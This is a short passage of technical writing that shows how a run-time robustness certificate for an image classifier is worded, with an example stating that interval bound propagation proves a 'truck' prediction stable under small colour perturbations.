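For a certificate computed in operation, the statement is shorter and has to say that the label is unknown:

> Classifier 3.0 predicts "truck" for input 51,207, whose correct class is unknown. IBP in 32-bit floating point with outward rounding proves that shifting any of the colour values by up to 2/255 does not change this prediction, as long as the network performs the same operations in the same order.
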